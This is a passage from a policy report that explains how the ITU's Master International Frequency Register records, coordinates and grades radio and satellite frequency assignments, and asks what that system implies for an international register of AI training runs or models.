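# The Master International Frequency Register as a precedent for international AI system registration

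## Radio interference, the ITU and the purpose of a register

The Master International Frequency Register (Master Register) is the worldwide record of the radio frequencies that states have authorised their stations to use. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, maintains it under a treaty called the Radio Regulations. A government submits the technical details of a station, an ITU office checks them against the treaty, and a favourable entry obliges other governments to take that station into account when they plan their own. Could states declare and register powerful AI systems in the same way? Radio and AI have little in common as engineering, so the comparison has to start with the problem the register solved for radio and how little power states gave up to solve it.

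### Signals that cross borders

A receiver picks up whatever energy reaches it on the frequency it is tuned to, so if two transmitters within range share that frequency, it picks up both. According to a US Navy report of December 1899, quoted in *The Untold History of “Harmful Interference”* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025), the signals between two stations "become confused and unintelligible" once a third station within range starts signalling. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the interference usually affects the newcomer too, so two stations on one frequency can make each other useless.

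A government can stop its own stations from interfering with one another, but it has no authority over transmitters in other countries. When nine countries met in Berlin in 1903 to discuss wireless telegraphy, the German delegate pointed out that radio waves spread in all directions and that nobody had fully worked out how neighbouring stations could operate side by side.

Broadcasting made the problem much worse. In the early 1920s, according to Inventing Europe's *Chaos in the airwaves*, European stations transmitted on whatever wavelength suited them, and listeners lost their programmes to stations in other countries. The magazine Radio Broadcast reported that an early remedy, the Geneva Plan, set up channels 10 kilocycles apart, with 83 reserved for one station each and 16 to be shared. The magazine counted about two hundred European stations on the air or about to open, which left about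 seven for each shared channel.

Broadcasters knew they were ruining their own business by interfering with one another's signals. Gorman's *International Radiotelegraph Conference* describes radio as a rare case in which both private and public interests sought regulation in order to survive. AI developers have no obvious equivalent motive, since one company's training does not interfere with another's.

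The treaty requires stations to avoid "harmful interference", a term states first defined in 1947. It now means interference that endangers a radionavigation or other safety service, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service operating within the rules. The definition sets no numerical threshold, and Tenhula and Frank collect years of complaints about that, including a 2014 white paper in which advisers to the US communications regulator called the judgement of whether interference is harmful "technically complex and highly subjective". Even so, engineers on both sides of a dispute can measure the same signal, and an operator who loses contact with a ship or an aircraft can tell that something is wrong without a definition.

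### Allocation, allotment and assignment

States divide up the spectrum through allocations, allotments and assignments. The definitions below shorten those in ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023), the Dutch government's English-language publication of the current treaty. An allocation reserves a band of frequencies for a type of service, such as broadcasting or air navigation. An allotment is the entry of a particular channel in an agreed plan, for one or more countries to use in a stated area. An assignment is a state's authorisation for one station to use a frequency under stated conditions.

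For a local FM station, the allocation is the treaty provision that sets aside a band around 100 megahertz for broadcasting. If a group of neighbouring countries then agrees on a plan that lets one of them use 98.5 megahertz in its northern province, that is an allotment. The assignment is that country's regulator authorising the station to transmit on 98.5 megahertz from a particular mast at a particular power. Many bands have no plan, and in those a government goes straight from allocation to assignment, after negotiating where necessary with states whose stations the new one might affect. The ITU calls that negotiation coordination.

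The Master Register records frequency assignments. Allison (2023), in *ITU's Evolving Regulatory Regime for Satellite Registration*, treats an ordinary licence from a national regulator as one form of assignment. Permission to transmit therefore comes from the state, not from the entry in the Register.

### Atlantic City, 1947

Governments had kept lists before. A 1927 conference in Washington gave protection to the first country to request a frequency, and regulations agreed in Cairo in 1938 required governments to report the frequency and maximum power of any fixed, land or broadcasting station capable of causing international interference. The war made the resulting list inaccurate. According to Tenhula and Frank, it included many stations that no longer existed and omitted many that governments had set up without registering. In 1946 the United States proposed a permanent board to take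 over the work.

Delegates met in Atlantic City, New Jersey, from May to October 1947 and rewrote the international radio rules. The text they signed, which the British government reprinted as ITU's *International Radio Regulations* (1948), provided for the Master Register and an International Frequency Registration Board to run it. The Board's first duty was to record assignments in an orderly way, to establish the date, purpose and technical characteristics of each "with a view to ensuring formal international recognition thereof". It was also to advise states on fitting as many channels as practicable into the parts of the spectrum where international interference might occur. It reviewed old entries to remove inactive ones, with the agreement of the country concerned. If a state complained of harmful interference, the Board could investigate and then make a recommendation.

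The drafters tried to keep governments from influencing the Board's decisions. The Board had eleven members, all of different nationalities, and each needed technical training in radio and practical experience of assigning frequencies. They were to decide on assignments "solely on an engineering basis" and to serve as "custodians of an international public trust", with no duty to represent their countries or regions. No member could take instructions from a government or a company, or hold a financial interest in any branch of telecommunication. States agreed not to try to influence the members. A country with a direct interest in a case could, at its own expense, send a technical expert to argue it before the Board.

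The Board could realistically be expected to decide on engineering grounds because most of the questions it faced were technical, such as whether a frequency fit the table of allocations or whether a station would probably interfere with one already in the register. The Board could not shut down a transmitter over an unfavorable finding. If a government insisted on a frequency that did not fit the rules, the Board could still record it in a second column, where entries had weaker standing.

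The new system took much longer to arrive than the founding text suggests. According to a United Nations document, the old list stopped being published only after February 1952, and stations in much of the shortwave range needed years to move gradually to their new frequencies. A provisional Master Radio Frequency Record served in the meantime. The Master Register replaced it on 1 May 1961, as ITU's *Administrative Radio Conference (Geneva, 1959)* recounts. Getting from the treaty to a working register took nearly fourteen years, even though states already agreed that they needed one.

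### Who does what today

The first Board shrank from eleven members to five in 1967 and was abolished in the reforms of the early 1990s. ITU's *International Frequency Registration Board (IFRB), 1947-1993* explains that a review committee had proposed separating the Board's high-level regulatory decisions from its administrative work, which a conference did in December 1992. The conference replaced the five full-time members with a part-time Radio Regulations Board of nine and, according to ITU's *Additional Plenipotentiary Conference (Geneva, 1992)*, merged two specialised secretariats into a Radiocommunication Bureau. The new Board's first elected members took office on 1 January 1995. A conference in 1998 increased the membership to twelve, where it remains.

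Only an administration, the government department that carries out a state's ITU obligations, can submit a notice, which is the formal statement of an assignment's technical characteristics. Even a large satellite company needs a government to file for it. Allison notes that around 900 companies and other organisations take part in the ITU's technical work, but they are observers without a vote at the treaty conferences.

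The Bureau examines each notice and maintains the Master Register. The Board meets several times a year. ITU's *Radio Regulations Board (RRB), 1994-present* lists the Board's main tasks: it approves the procedural rules that the Bureau applies, hears appeals against the Bureau's decisions, and takes up cases that the rules do not settle. World radiocommunication conferences, which states hold every three to four years, set the Radio Regulations. Each state has one vote, but states decide most things by consensus. The latest edition of the Regulations came into force on 1 January 2025, runs to more than 2,000 pages (ITU, 2024), and applies to 193 member states.

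Board members are still formally custodians of a public trust, but their elections are political events. The most recent was in Doha in November 2026, at the conference that also elected Eric Fournier of France to direct the Bureau. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, counts a seat on the Board among the American victories there and notes that the elections shut out Russia. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, likewise presented the re-election of China's candidate, Cheng Jianjun, as a national success in *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), and said that he would chair the Board in 2027. Neither account offers evidence that members vote on instructions, but both treat seats on the Board as national prizes, even though their holders are barred from representing their countries. An AI counterpart would face the same pressure, probably more strongly, because measurement would settle fewer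 of its cases.

Satellites have complicated the work of all these bodies. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator and matches the Earth's rotation, so it appears stationary from the ground and a fixed dish can point at it. All geostationary satellites share this one orbit, and those on the same frequencies need space between them. Non-geostationary satellites move across the sky, and those in low orbits pass out of view within minutes, so continuous service requires a constellation of them. In the late 1990s the Master Register covered 1,325 geostationary networks and 153 non-geostationary ones, according to ITU's *Sharing the Spectrum*. By 2023 Allison was describing an unprecedented surge of filings for large constellations in low orbit. The treaty classes both frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources to which countries should have equitable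 access.

### Training runs and deployed models

An AI register could list models or training runs. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusts automatically as the model learns from data. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Its size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, written as a power of ten. A run of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would take about 116 days in a data centre that sustained 10^19 operations a second. "Frontier" runs aim to produce the most capable models of their time.

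A deployed model is one that people or organisations outside its development team can use, whether a company offers it through a website or lets anyone download its weights. A company that trains a model but keeps it within the development team has carried out a training run but has not deployed the model.

Neither a training run nor a deployed model closely resembles a radio station. A training run is a time-limited event and emits no signal that a neighbour's receiver could pick up. A deployed model, like a station, keeps operating after launch, but identical copies can run in many places at once, and its developer can change it from week to week.

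### Declaration, registration and licensing

People who propose an international register for AI may mean any of three arrangements. Declaration means telling an authority that an activity is planned or under way, without needing approval. Registration means entering a declared item in an official record, and the entry may carry legal status. Licensing means that anyone who wants to act must first get permission.

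Suppose a government tells an international office that a company on its territory will begin a run of 10^26 operations in March. This is a declaration, and the company can start in March even if no one reads it. If the office checks the details and enters the run in a record that other governments can consult, the run is registered. If the company must wait for the office to agree, the office is issuing licences, even if the treaty calls them something else. Existing AI rules do not all distinguish declaration, registration and licensing in the same way.

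Declaration, registration and licensing have very different requirements. A declaration needs little more than a form and an address to send it to, and its value depends on the honesty of whoever fills it in. Registration needs an office that can assess what it receives, and states need a reason to want an entry. Licensing would require states to give another body the power to refuse them and to comply when it does.

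Radio uses licensing, declaration and registration at different levels. National regulators license stations, administrations declare them to the Bureau by sending in notices, and the Bureau registers them. When the Bureau finds that a planned station would probably cause harmful interference, it returns the notice so that the administration can change the design. According to ITU, the administration may still go ahead on the condition that its station causes no interference to stations that conform to the rules, and the Bureau then records the assignment with a remark to that effect. The system has never included an international licence, so the Master Register is not a precedent for licensing training runs internationally.

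## How a frequency assignment gets into the register

Only some licensed stations have to appear in the Master Register. Under ITU's current Radio Regulations, an administration must notify an assignment to the Bureau if the station could cause harmful interference to another country's services or will carry international communications. It must also do so if the frequency requires coordination, or belongs to an international plan with no notification procedure of its own. Notification is also required if the administration wants other states to take the assignment into account, which the treaty calls international recognition. An assignment that breaks the rules can still be entered in the Register for information.

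Administrations do not file notices for ships, other mobile stations or radio amateurs. For shortwave broadcasting, they send the Bureau a schedule twice a year under a separate procedure. When many similar stations will use a frequency across an area, an administration can often file one notice describing a typical station and the area, instead of one for each station. Broadcasting stations still need individual notices. An AI register would need a similar rule so that one notice could cover a model that runs as thousands of identical copies.

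Each national administration decides whether its own stations could cause interference abroad. In ITU's *Notification of frequency assignments for recording in the Master Register* (2018), a guide for national officials, the Bureau asks them to submit a notice when they think the conditions for notification apply. Under this procedure, the Bureau cannot add a station that its government has chosen not to report.

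### The contents of a notice

Appendix 4 of the Regulations lists the data that a notice must contain, which vary with the type of station. For a terrestrial station, the administration sends one notice for each transmitting frequency, describing the transmitter and the stations that will receive its signal. For a satellite network, it gives the orbital position or, for a non-geostationary network, the number of orbital planes and of satellites in each. It also describes the area the network will serve and its earth stations (the ground stations that communicate with the satellites). A notice includes the date on which the administration expects to bring the assignment into use.

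For ground stations, the administration submits all of this to the Bureau as a structured text file, through a website open only to people it has nominated. ITU strongly recommends first checking the file for gaps and errors with its online tool, because the Bureau returns incomplete notices. A notice gets no place in the queue until the administration has supplied all the required data.

### Stations on the ground

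For an ordinary terrestrial station in a band with no plan, the administration has to do little more than send a notice. It sends the notice no earlier than three months before the station starts operating. The Bureau has two months to publish a complete notice in Part 1 of its International Frequency Information Circular, the periodical in which it announces filings to all administrations. Publication serves as acknowledgement of receipt and lets the administration check that the Bureau has the details right. The Bureau then examines the notice. If the finding is favourable, the Bureau publishes the assignment in Part 2 of the circular and enters it in the Master Register. Otherwise, it publishes the notice in Part 3 and returns it to the administration with reasons.

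Some stations need more work beforehand. If an international plan covers the band, the administration must check that the plan gives it that frequency with those technical characteristics, and apply to modify the plan if not. In certain bands, the allocation table also requires it to seek other states' agreement. A transmitter close to another country's earth station may need coordination, which the administration requests directly from that country.

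### Satellites

The satellite procedure starts years earlier and takes one of two forms. Some networks, all of them non-geostationary, need no coordination. For these, the administration sends the Bureau a general description of the network for "advance publication", no more than seven years before the planned start and preferably at least two. The Bureau publishes it within two months. Any administration that expects unacceptable interference then has four months to send comments. If it sends none, the filing administration may assume that it has no objection.

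When another administration comments, both sides must try to solve the problem. The filing administration must first look for solutions that don't require changes to other countries' networks, and it can ask for such changes only if it finds none. It can submit its notice without anyone's agreement. It can also send the notice at the same time as the description, but the Bureau will treat the notice as arriving no earlier than four months after publication. Advance publication is the part of the radio system closest to a pure declaration, and under the treaty, its main purpose is to inform.

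Geostationary networks in bands without a plan need coordination, as do non-geostationary systems in bands where the allocation table requires it. The filing administration sends the Bureau a coordination request with detailed technical data. The Bureau checks that the request fits the allocation table and calculates which other administrations the network might affect. It has four months to publish the request with a list of those administrations. An administration left off the list can ask to be added within four months of publication if it gives technical reasons. The filing administration can likewise ask the Bureau to remove a name.

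Each administration on the list has four months from publication to agree or disagree. One that disagrees must identify which of its own assignments it is worried about and offer what suggestions it can for a solution. If it has not supplied this information after two requests from the Bureau, it is in the same position as an administration that never replied.

Silence puts an administration at a disadvantage, because the treaty treats it as having promised not to complain if the new assignment interferes with its own, and not to let its own cause harmful interference to the new one. For most coordination involving non-geostationary systems, this applies after four months without a reply, although in many of these cases the Bureau sends all administrations a reminder 45 days before the period ends. Between two geostationary networks, an administration that the Bureau has listed gets more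 time. The filing administration must first ask the Bureau for help. The Bureau then requests a decision, waits 30 days, sends a reminder and waits another 15 days.

This prevents one unresponsive ministry from blocking everyone else, but it favours countries that can afford engineers to read every circular. The Board has made at least one exception. At Iran's request, the Bureau has since 28 February 2026 treated Iran as objecting to every filing that might affect it, according to ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). By July Iran was sending comments again, and the Board told the Bureau to end the arrangement if Iran confirmed that it was no longer necessary.

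Administrations that disagree negotiate by letter or in meetings, and either can ask the Bureau to assess the interference. If they change a network's design to reach agreement, the Bureau publishes the changes. The treaty sets no deadline for agreement. If they still disagree after the Bureau has given its conclusions, the filing administration must wait until six months after the original request or its publication, and can then submit its notice without the agreement. No satellite notice can reach the Bureau more than three years before the planned start.

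### The Bureau's examinations

The Bureau marks each complete notice with its date of receipt and examines notices in that order. It cannot act on a notice that has a technical bearing on an earlier one until it has reached a finding on the earlier one, so one difficult case can delay several others. The main examinations are listed below with their numbers in the treaty.

| Examination | Question | If the finding is favourable | If the finding is unfavourable |
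|---|---|---|---|
| No. 11.31 | Does the assignment fit the allocation table and the treaty's other provisions? | The Bureau goes on to any further examination that applies, or records the assignment. | The Bureau returns the notice, unless the administration undertakes to cause no harmful interference and claim no protection. In that case the Bureau records the assignment for information. |
| No. 11.32 | Has the administration completed the coordination it needed? | The Bureau records the assignment with the names of the administrations that agreed. | The Bureau returns the notice, unless the administration states that it could not complete coordination and a test of probable interference applies. |
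| No. 11.32A | Is harmful interference probable, to or from the assignments of administrations that have not agreed? | The Bureau records the assignment and lists those administrations separately from the ones that agreed. | The Bureau returns the notice. If the administration resubmits it and insists, the Bureau records the assignment under No. 11.41 and names the administrations whose assignments led to the finding. |

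A similar test, No. 11.33, covers failed coordination between earth stations and terrestrial stations. If a plan exists, the Bureau also checks the notice against it.

The interference test under No. 11.32A prevents a state from vetoing another's assignment by refusing to agree to it. A state can refuse for any reason, commercial or political, but if the Bureau calculates that harmful interference is improbable, the assignment still goes into the Master Register. If the finding is unfavourable, the filing state can still insist on registration, provided it eliminates any harmful interference to the assignments on which the finding was based. When the Bureau cannot do the calculation, it tells the filing state, which may resubmit the notice as though the finding had been unfavourable.

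Radio engineers use technical criteria to work out which states to consult and later to judge whether an objection has substance. A declaration of an AI training run could contain equally definite figures, such as the planned compute and the start date, but no accepted formula turns those figures into a list of affected countries. An office that registered training runs could check that a declaration was complete, but to go further it would have to treat either every state or no state as affected.

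The Bureau compares a new satellite notice with the recorded assignments and with networks that have reached the coordination stage but whose administrations have not yet sent a notice. According to a footnote in ITU's *Notification and recording of frequency assignments*, the 2015 text of the relevant article, the Bureau considers those networks in the order it published them. A coordination request can therefore count against a later applicant years before anyone builds the satellite.

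Many findings hold only in relation to particular states. In some bands, the allocation table requires other states' agreement. If some of those states object, the same 2015 text still allows the Bureau to record the assignment with a favourable finding, provided the station neither causes harmful interference to the objectors' services nor claims protection from them. If a state has agreed only for a limited period, the Bureau notes that the assignment is valid only for that period.

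Findings can also change. The Bureau reviews an unfavourable finding if the older assignment behind it never comes into use, and removes the remark if the two administrations later reach agreement. It also reviews entries after each world radiocommunication conference, because a changed allocation can affect whether an assignment conforms. In November 2025 the Board took note of one such review, which ITU reports covered 5,032 assignments to fixed and mobile stations in bands that the 2023 conference had changed.

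The Bureau does not examine whether a country needs the frequency or already has more than its share. The South Asian Telecommunication Regulators' Council (SATRC, 2025) credits the Master Register with ensuring that all member states have fair access to the spectrum. That is reasonable for bands with a plan, but in other bands the procedure mostly favours whoever files early.

When an administration sends its notice before the station is operating, the Bureau makes the entry provisional. Satellite notices can arrive three years ahead, so the Master Register includes entries for satellites that are still on the ground. The Bureau sends a reminder before the deadline for bringing the assignment into use. If the Bureau receives no confirmation within 30 days after the deadline, it informs the administration and cancels the entry.

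### A worked example

Suppose Ruritania wants a geostationary satellite at 40 degrees east, in a band with no plan. The Bureau receives its complete coordination request on 1 March 2027. If the Bureau meets its four-month deadline, it publishes the request on 1 July 2027 and lists three administrations that the network might affect: Freedonia, Sylvania and Graustark. They have until 1 November to reply.

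Freedonia agrees in September. Graustark refuses in October and sends details of its own satellite, which uses the same frequencies two degrees away. Sylvania does not reply, so on 2 November Ruritania asks the Bureau for help. The Bureau writes to Sylvania the next day, sends a reminder on 3 December and waits until 18 December. Sylvania still has not answered, so from then on it counts under the treaty as having accepted the network.

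Ruritania and Graustark negotiate throughout 2028. Ruritania offers to lower its power over part of Graustark's territory, Graustark wants a larger reduction, and they ask the Bureau to assess the interference. Graustark still wants the larger reduction after seeing the Bureau's conclusions. The six-month wait adds no delay, because it began when the request was published and ended on 1 January 2028. Ruritania plans to start service on 1 June 2031, so it could send its notice from 1 June 2028. It sends the notice on 1 March 2029 and states that it could not complete coordination with Graustark.

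The Bureau publishes the notice within two months and examines it. The assignment fits the allocation table, so it passes No. 11.31. It fails No. 11.32 because Graustark has not agreed. The Bureau calculates under No. 11.32A that harmful interference between the two satellites is probable, and it returns the notice on 1 September 2029.

Ruritania now has six months to resubmit the notice. After that, the Bureau would treat it as a new notice with a new date of receipt. Ruritania resubmits on 1 October 2029 and insists that the Bureau reconsider it. The Bureau records the assignment under No. 11.41, notes Graustark's name in the entry, and makes the entry provisional because the satellite is still being built.

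The satellite reaches 40 degrees east on 1 June 2031 and stays there for the 90 days the treaty requires, until 30 August. Ruritania confirms this to the Bureau in September, and the entry becomes final four and a half years after the coordination request, with the remark about Graustark still attached. If Graustark had agreed in 2028, the Bureau would have recorded the assignment without the remark, but Ruritania would still have needed to keep the same satellite in the same place before the entry became final.

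### Filing volumes and delays

Ruritania's dates assume that the Bureau publishes its request on time, but the Bureau has been publishing requests late. In February 2026 it was taking 14 months instead of four to publish coordination requests, according to ITU's *Report to the thirty-third meeting of the Radiocommunication Advisory Group* (2026). It had published no request received after 5 November 2024, and more than 190 of the requests received in 2025 had not yet reached the invoicing stage.

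At that pace the Bureau would publish Ruritania's request on 1 May 2028, and the other administrations would have until 1 September to reply. The treaty gives Ruritania seven years from its request to bring the satellite into use, and the Bureau's delay does not extend that deadline. Ruritania would spend 18 of its 84 months waiting to find out who objects, instead of the eight intended under the rules.

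ITU reports that every other type of filing was within its time limit. This assurance is weaker because the Bureau measures itself against ITU's own operational plan where the treaty sets no limit. For satellites that had needed coordination, the most recent notice the Bureau had published had arrived on 21 December 2024.

The number of filings is also a poor measure of the work involved, since one filing can cover a single satellite or many thousands. Mario Maniewicz, then the Bureau's Director, told the Board in March 2026 that one administration had filed for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025 and that another had promised even more. He did not expect operators to launch them all, but he said the Bureau still had to process the filings and would be overwhelmed whether the satellites came in one huge filing or many small ones (ITU, *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations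 Board*, 2026).

Budget constraints had led to a recruitment freeze that left several posts vacant, which made the delays worse, and software faults were blocking some of the processing. ITU's accounting rules also contributed, because ITU cannot count the fee for a filing as revenue until the Bureau has published the filing. As a result, the backlog was tying up about 4.2 million Swiss francs by the end of 2025. Recruitment had resumed by March 2026. The Bureau hoped to clear the backlog within nine to 12 months of the new engineers starting work, but said that they would need extensive training because nobody outside the Bureau does the same job.

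The number of networks waiting had been falling since May 2025, but slowly. In March 2026 Yvon Henri, a member of the Board, warned that administrations and operators might start to disregard the Radio Regulations if the delays went on. In April the chair of the Bureau's advisory group sent a note to the ITU Council, which oversees the organisation's budget, asking for enough resources to meet the treaty's deadlines (ITU, 2026). The Council agreed to strengthen the satellite department for two years.

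## What an entry confers: recognition, priority and protection

Once its entry becomes final in 2031, Ruritania has a claim to be considered when other governments plan their stations, but it does not own its orbital slot. The claim comes from Article 8 of the Radio Regulations, which sets out the status of recorded assignments, and its strength depends partly on the remarks the Bureau has attached to the entry.

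### Recognition

Under No. 8.1 of ITU's current Regulations, a state's international rights and obligations regarding its own and other states' frequency assignments come either from the recording of those assignments in the Master Register or from their conformity with a plan. The rest of the Regulations and the terms of the plan can limit these rights. No. 8.3 gives an assignment recorded with a favourable finding under No. 11.31 "the right to international recognition", which means that other governments must take it into account when assigning frequencies to their own stations, to prevent harmful interference. If the band requires coordination or has a plan, the assignment also has a status that depends on the outcome of the coordination or plan procedures.

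This is a modest right. It belongs to the administration, so if a foreign government ignores a satellite company's network, the company needs its own government to object. Other administrations only have to take the assignment into account when they choose frequencies, and they can go ahead if they conclude that a new station will do no harm. Article 8 does not reserve a frequency for one user, and dozens of states can hold recognised assignments on the same frequency if their stations are far enough apart.

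Recognition depends on only one of the Bureau's examinations, the check against the allocation table and the treaty's other provisions. Ruritania passed that check, so its satellite has international recognition even though Graustark's refusal kept Ruritania from completing coordination.

A state that does not record a station in the Register gets no recognition for it, unless the assignment conforms to a plan. The station may work well for years, but No. 8.3 does not require other governments to take it into account when they assign frequencies.

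### Priority

Suppose that in 2032 Freedonia wants its own satellite at 41 degrees east, on the same frequencies as Ruritania's and Graustark's. Under No. 9.6 it must first coordinate with both countries, which means waiting for their answers and probably changing its design. Ruritania and Graustark did not have to coordinate with Freedonia, because it had not yet filed for its satellite. This is why people describe the system as "first come, first served".

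Priority depends on the date of filing. Under No. 7.5A, a station gains no priority from operating before its administration has begun coordination or, where coordination is unnecessary, before it has notified the assignment. A state could operate a satellite for five years without filing and still have to coordinate with a state that filed last month and has not yet built one.

Under No. 11.43B, a state can also change an assignment and keep its original date of entry, if the assignment still fits the allocation table and the Bureau finds that the changes do not make interference to recorded assignments more likely. The state can replace an ageing satellite under the same entry, so an early filing can benefit it long after the first satellite has stopped working.

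Under the ITU's own texts, however, filing early gives no lasting priority. Resolution 2, a conference resolution on equitable use of satellite orbits and frequencies, provides that registering and using satellite frequencies gives no country permanent priority and must not obstruct other countries' space systems. States with registered frequencies are to take all practicable measures to make room for newcomers. The Board's Rules of Procedure for the Bureau go further in a comment on No. 9.6, under which an administration gains no particular priority by being the first to begin advance publication or coordination. According to the same comment, the Bureau identifies affected states to establish whom the newcomer should consult, and doing so does not rank anyone's rights to an orbital position.

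"First come, first served" is therefore only partly accurate, because a later filer has to seek the earlier filer's agreement but can still enter the Register if the earlier filer simply refuses. No. 9.53 requires both sides to make every possible effort to overcome the difficulties. The earlier filer still has the better bargaining position, because Resolution 2 does not define which measures are practicable or require a state to move a working satellite or give up part of its bandwidth. Freedonia is therefore more likely to pay for a redesign than Ruritania is. Resolution 2 denies early filers a permanent legal title, but in practice they keep much of their advantage for as long as they keep their entries, which the Bureau can cancel if they stop using the recorded frequencies.

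### Protection

If Ruritania and Freedonia have coordinated their satellites, they have normally agreed on power levels and coverage that both can tolerate. If one satellite still interferes with the other once both are operating, both countries are urged under No. 7.8 to show "the utmost goodwill and mutual cooperation" and to consider the technical and operational facts. The newer satellite does not automatically have to switch off. Interference to safety services, such as aircraft navigation, requires immediate action.

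The rule is stricter for an assignment that the Bureau recorded over an objection, such as Ruritania's. Under No. 11.42, if Ruritania's satellite causes harmful interference to Graustark's recorded assignment, Ruritania must eliminate the interference immediately after it receives a report with the details. Graustark has to experience and document the interference to trigger this duty, because the Bureau's earlier calculation that interference was probable is not enough.

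The two governments must then cooperate and can ask the Bureau for help. If either tells the Bureau that all efforts have failed, the Bureau prepares a report for the Board's next meeting, where the Board can cancel Ruritania's assignment. The Board meets only a few times a year, so Graustark could wait months for a decision on interference that Ruritania was supposed to eliminate immediately.

Ruritania must give way to Graustark, whose assignments led to the unfavourable finding, but its weaker position applies only to those assignments. When the Bureau examines later notices for probable interference, it counts assignments recorded under No. 11.41 along with the others, so Freedonia has to treat Ruritania's satellite as an earlier one.

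An assignment that does not fit the allocation table, or breaks another provision, has the weakest status. The Bureau records such a "non-conforming" assignment only for information, after the administration has undertaken under No. 4.4 to cause no harmful interference and claim no protection. If the station interferes with a conforming one, No. 8.5 requires it to eliminate the interference as soon as the interference is reported, even if the non-conforming station began operating many years earlier.

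| | Coordinated with every affected state | Recorded over objections (No. 11.41) | Non-conforming, recorded for information (No. 8.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it fit the allocation table and the treaty's other provisions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it have international recognition? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do later filers have to take it into account? | Yes | Yes | No |
| When must it eliminate interference immediately? | When it affects a safety service. In other cases the governments look for a solution together. | Also when it actually interferes with a recorded assignment behind the unfavourable finding. | Whenever it actually interferes with a conforming station. |

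Governments built a simpler version of this grading into the Register in 1947. The Atlantic City regulations provided for a registration column and a notification column. A date in the registration column gave an assignment the right to international protection from harmful interference. The notification column recorded the use of frequencies that a government insisted on despite an unfavourable finding, but did not confer that right.

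The two columns let the Board record irregular stations without giving them the same rights as other entries. The Board could not shut down a transmitter, so leaving these stations out would have made the Register less accurate without clearing any frequencies. But if every entry had carried the same rights, governments would have had little reason to follow the rules. An international AI office would face a similar choice if a state declared a model that did not meet agreed standards. With a graded register, the office could record the model without approving it.

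### Bands with a plan

The priority rules were unlikely to satisfy countries that had no satellites when others began filing. In 1976 a group of equatorial states signed the Bogotá Declaration, which claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Other countries did not accept the claim, but they agreed to divide some of the satellite bands in advance, so that a country's share would not depend on how early it filed.

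At a planning conference, states divide a band among themselves in advance by agreeing on channels, service areas and, for satellites, orbital positions. No. 8.1 therefore treats conformity with a plan, as well as recording, as a source of rights. Appendices 30 and 30A contain plans for satellite broadcasting at around 12 gigahertz and for the links that carry programmes up to the satellites. Appendix 30B, which dates from a 1988 conference, covers satellites for general communications and gives each member state an allotment for serving its own territory. A country with no space industry keeps its allotment without filing anything, and applies to turn it into an assignment only when it has a satellite to use it.

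The main argument for planning is fairness to latecomers. A poor country may need thirty years to afford a satellite, and without a reserved share it would then have to negotiate with everyone who had filed in the meantime. Under a plan, it also doesn't need to hold a place by filing for a satellite it cannot afford.

The argument against planning is that it leaves spectrum idle and relies on guesses about future technology. The first satellite broadcasting plan, agreed in 1977, was designed for analogue television, and states had to revise it once digital broadcasting used each channel much more efficiently. A system based on filing order gives frequencies to whoever is ready to use them, and lets engineers design systems that the rule-makers did not foresee. A plan that gave each country one orbital position would have had no obvious place for a constellation of several thousand satellites.

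Reserved shares can also become less usable. The satellite plans let states add systems beyond their original shares if those systems meet technical limits, and interference from them can build up. In 2019 a world radiocommunication conference adopted Resolution 559, which gave countries with badly degraded shares in the broadcasting plan a special opportunity to apply for replacements.

Entries are graded in planned bands too. In the aeronautical bands covered by Appendix 27, an administration can notify an assignment that follows the plan's technical principles but not its allotments. The Bureau records such an assignment even if it finds that the assignment would not adequately protect the plan's allotments and the assignments already recorded with a favourable finding, but in that case it adds a symbol showing that the station must not cause them harmful interference.

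Planning works best when states can predict what everyone will need, as with national FM radio, where a country needs a certain number of channels and the technology changes slowly. Priority by filing order works better when demand is uneven and designs change quickly, but it favors countries that are already rich.

### Complaints about interference

Article 15 of the Regulations sets out what a state does when it suffers harmful interference. Its administration tries to identify the source and sends the details to the government responsible for the transmitter, using a standard form in Appendix 10. That government is expected to investigate and cooperate. If this fails, the complaining state can ask the Bureau for help, and the Bureau can take the case to the Board. The Board can make findings and recommendations, but neither body can fine a state or an operator. Article 48 of the ITU Constitution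 leaves states free to run their military radio installations as they wish, although they must, as far as possible, follow the rules on preventing harmful interference.

Interference complaints can be resolved. The United Kingdom reported interference to a shortwave frequency used by the BBC. According to ITU, China monitored the frequency and found only the BBC's English broadcast. British engineers had checked it daily since 26 March 2026 and found no interference either. In July the Board thanked both countries for their cooperation.

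Other disputes on the same agenda had no such result. Italy has long interfered with its neighbours' FM stations, in a band where a 1984 Geneva plan sets who may use which frequency. ITU reports that the old cases remained unresolved in July 2026 and that new ones had appeared. Italy was also still starting digital radio stations on frequencies it had not coordinated, although it reported no interference from them. It wanted a more balanced division of frequencies that would give it a reasonable number of additional assignments. The Board replied that Italy's difficulties came from its own decision not to follow the plan, and urged it to shut down its uncoordinated stations.

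According to France, Italy had also suspended their bilateral talks on FM because of infringement proceedings brought by the European Commission. The Board told Italy that those proceedings did not release it from its ITU obligations. Italy is a wealthy democracy with competent engineers and friendly neighbours, so neither war nor a lack of expertise explains its case. The interference continues because the neighbours cannot force Italy, through the ITU, to switch off stations that broadcasters and listeners want to keep.

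The procedure is even weaker in wartime, because a report is unlikely to stop a government that is interfering on purpose. Russia complained of deliberate interference from within Ukraine, since January 2025, with Yamal 402, a television and civilian communications satellite. Lithuania complained of interference to satellite navigation and mobile phone networks near its border with the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, and Russia did not answer its reports. The Board urged Ukraine and Russia to comply with the rules and asked the Bureau to keep helping.

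### Starlink terminals in Iran

The Board's longest recent test of its authority concerns licensing rather than interference. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, connects people through small terminals that they can carry across borders. Iran has never licensed the service, and in a case that first reached the Board in March 2023, it complained that terminals were operating on its territory anyway. It cited Article 18 of the Regulations, which forbids any private transmitting station without a licence from the government responsible for it, and Resolution 22, which allows satellite terminals to transmit from a country only if that country has authorised them.

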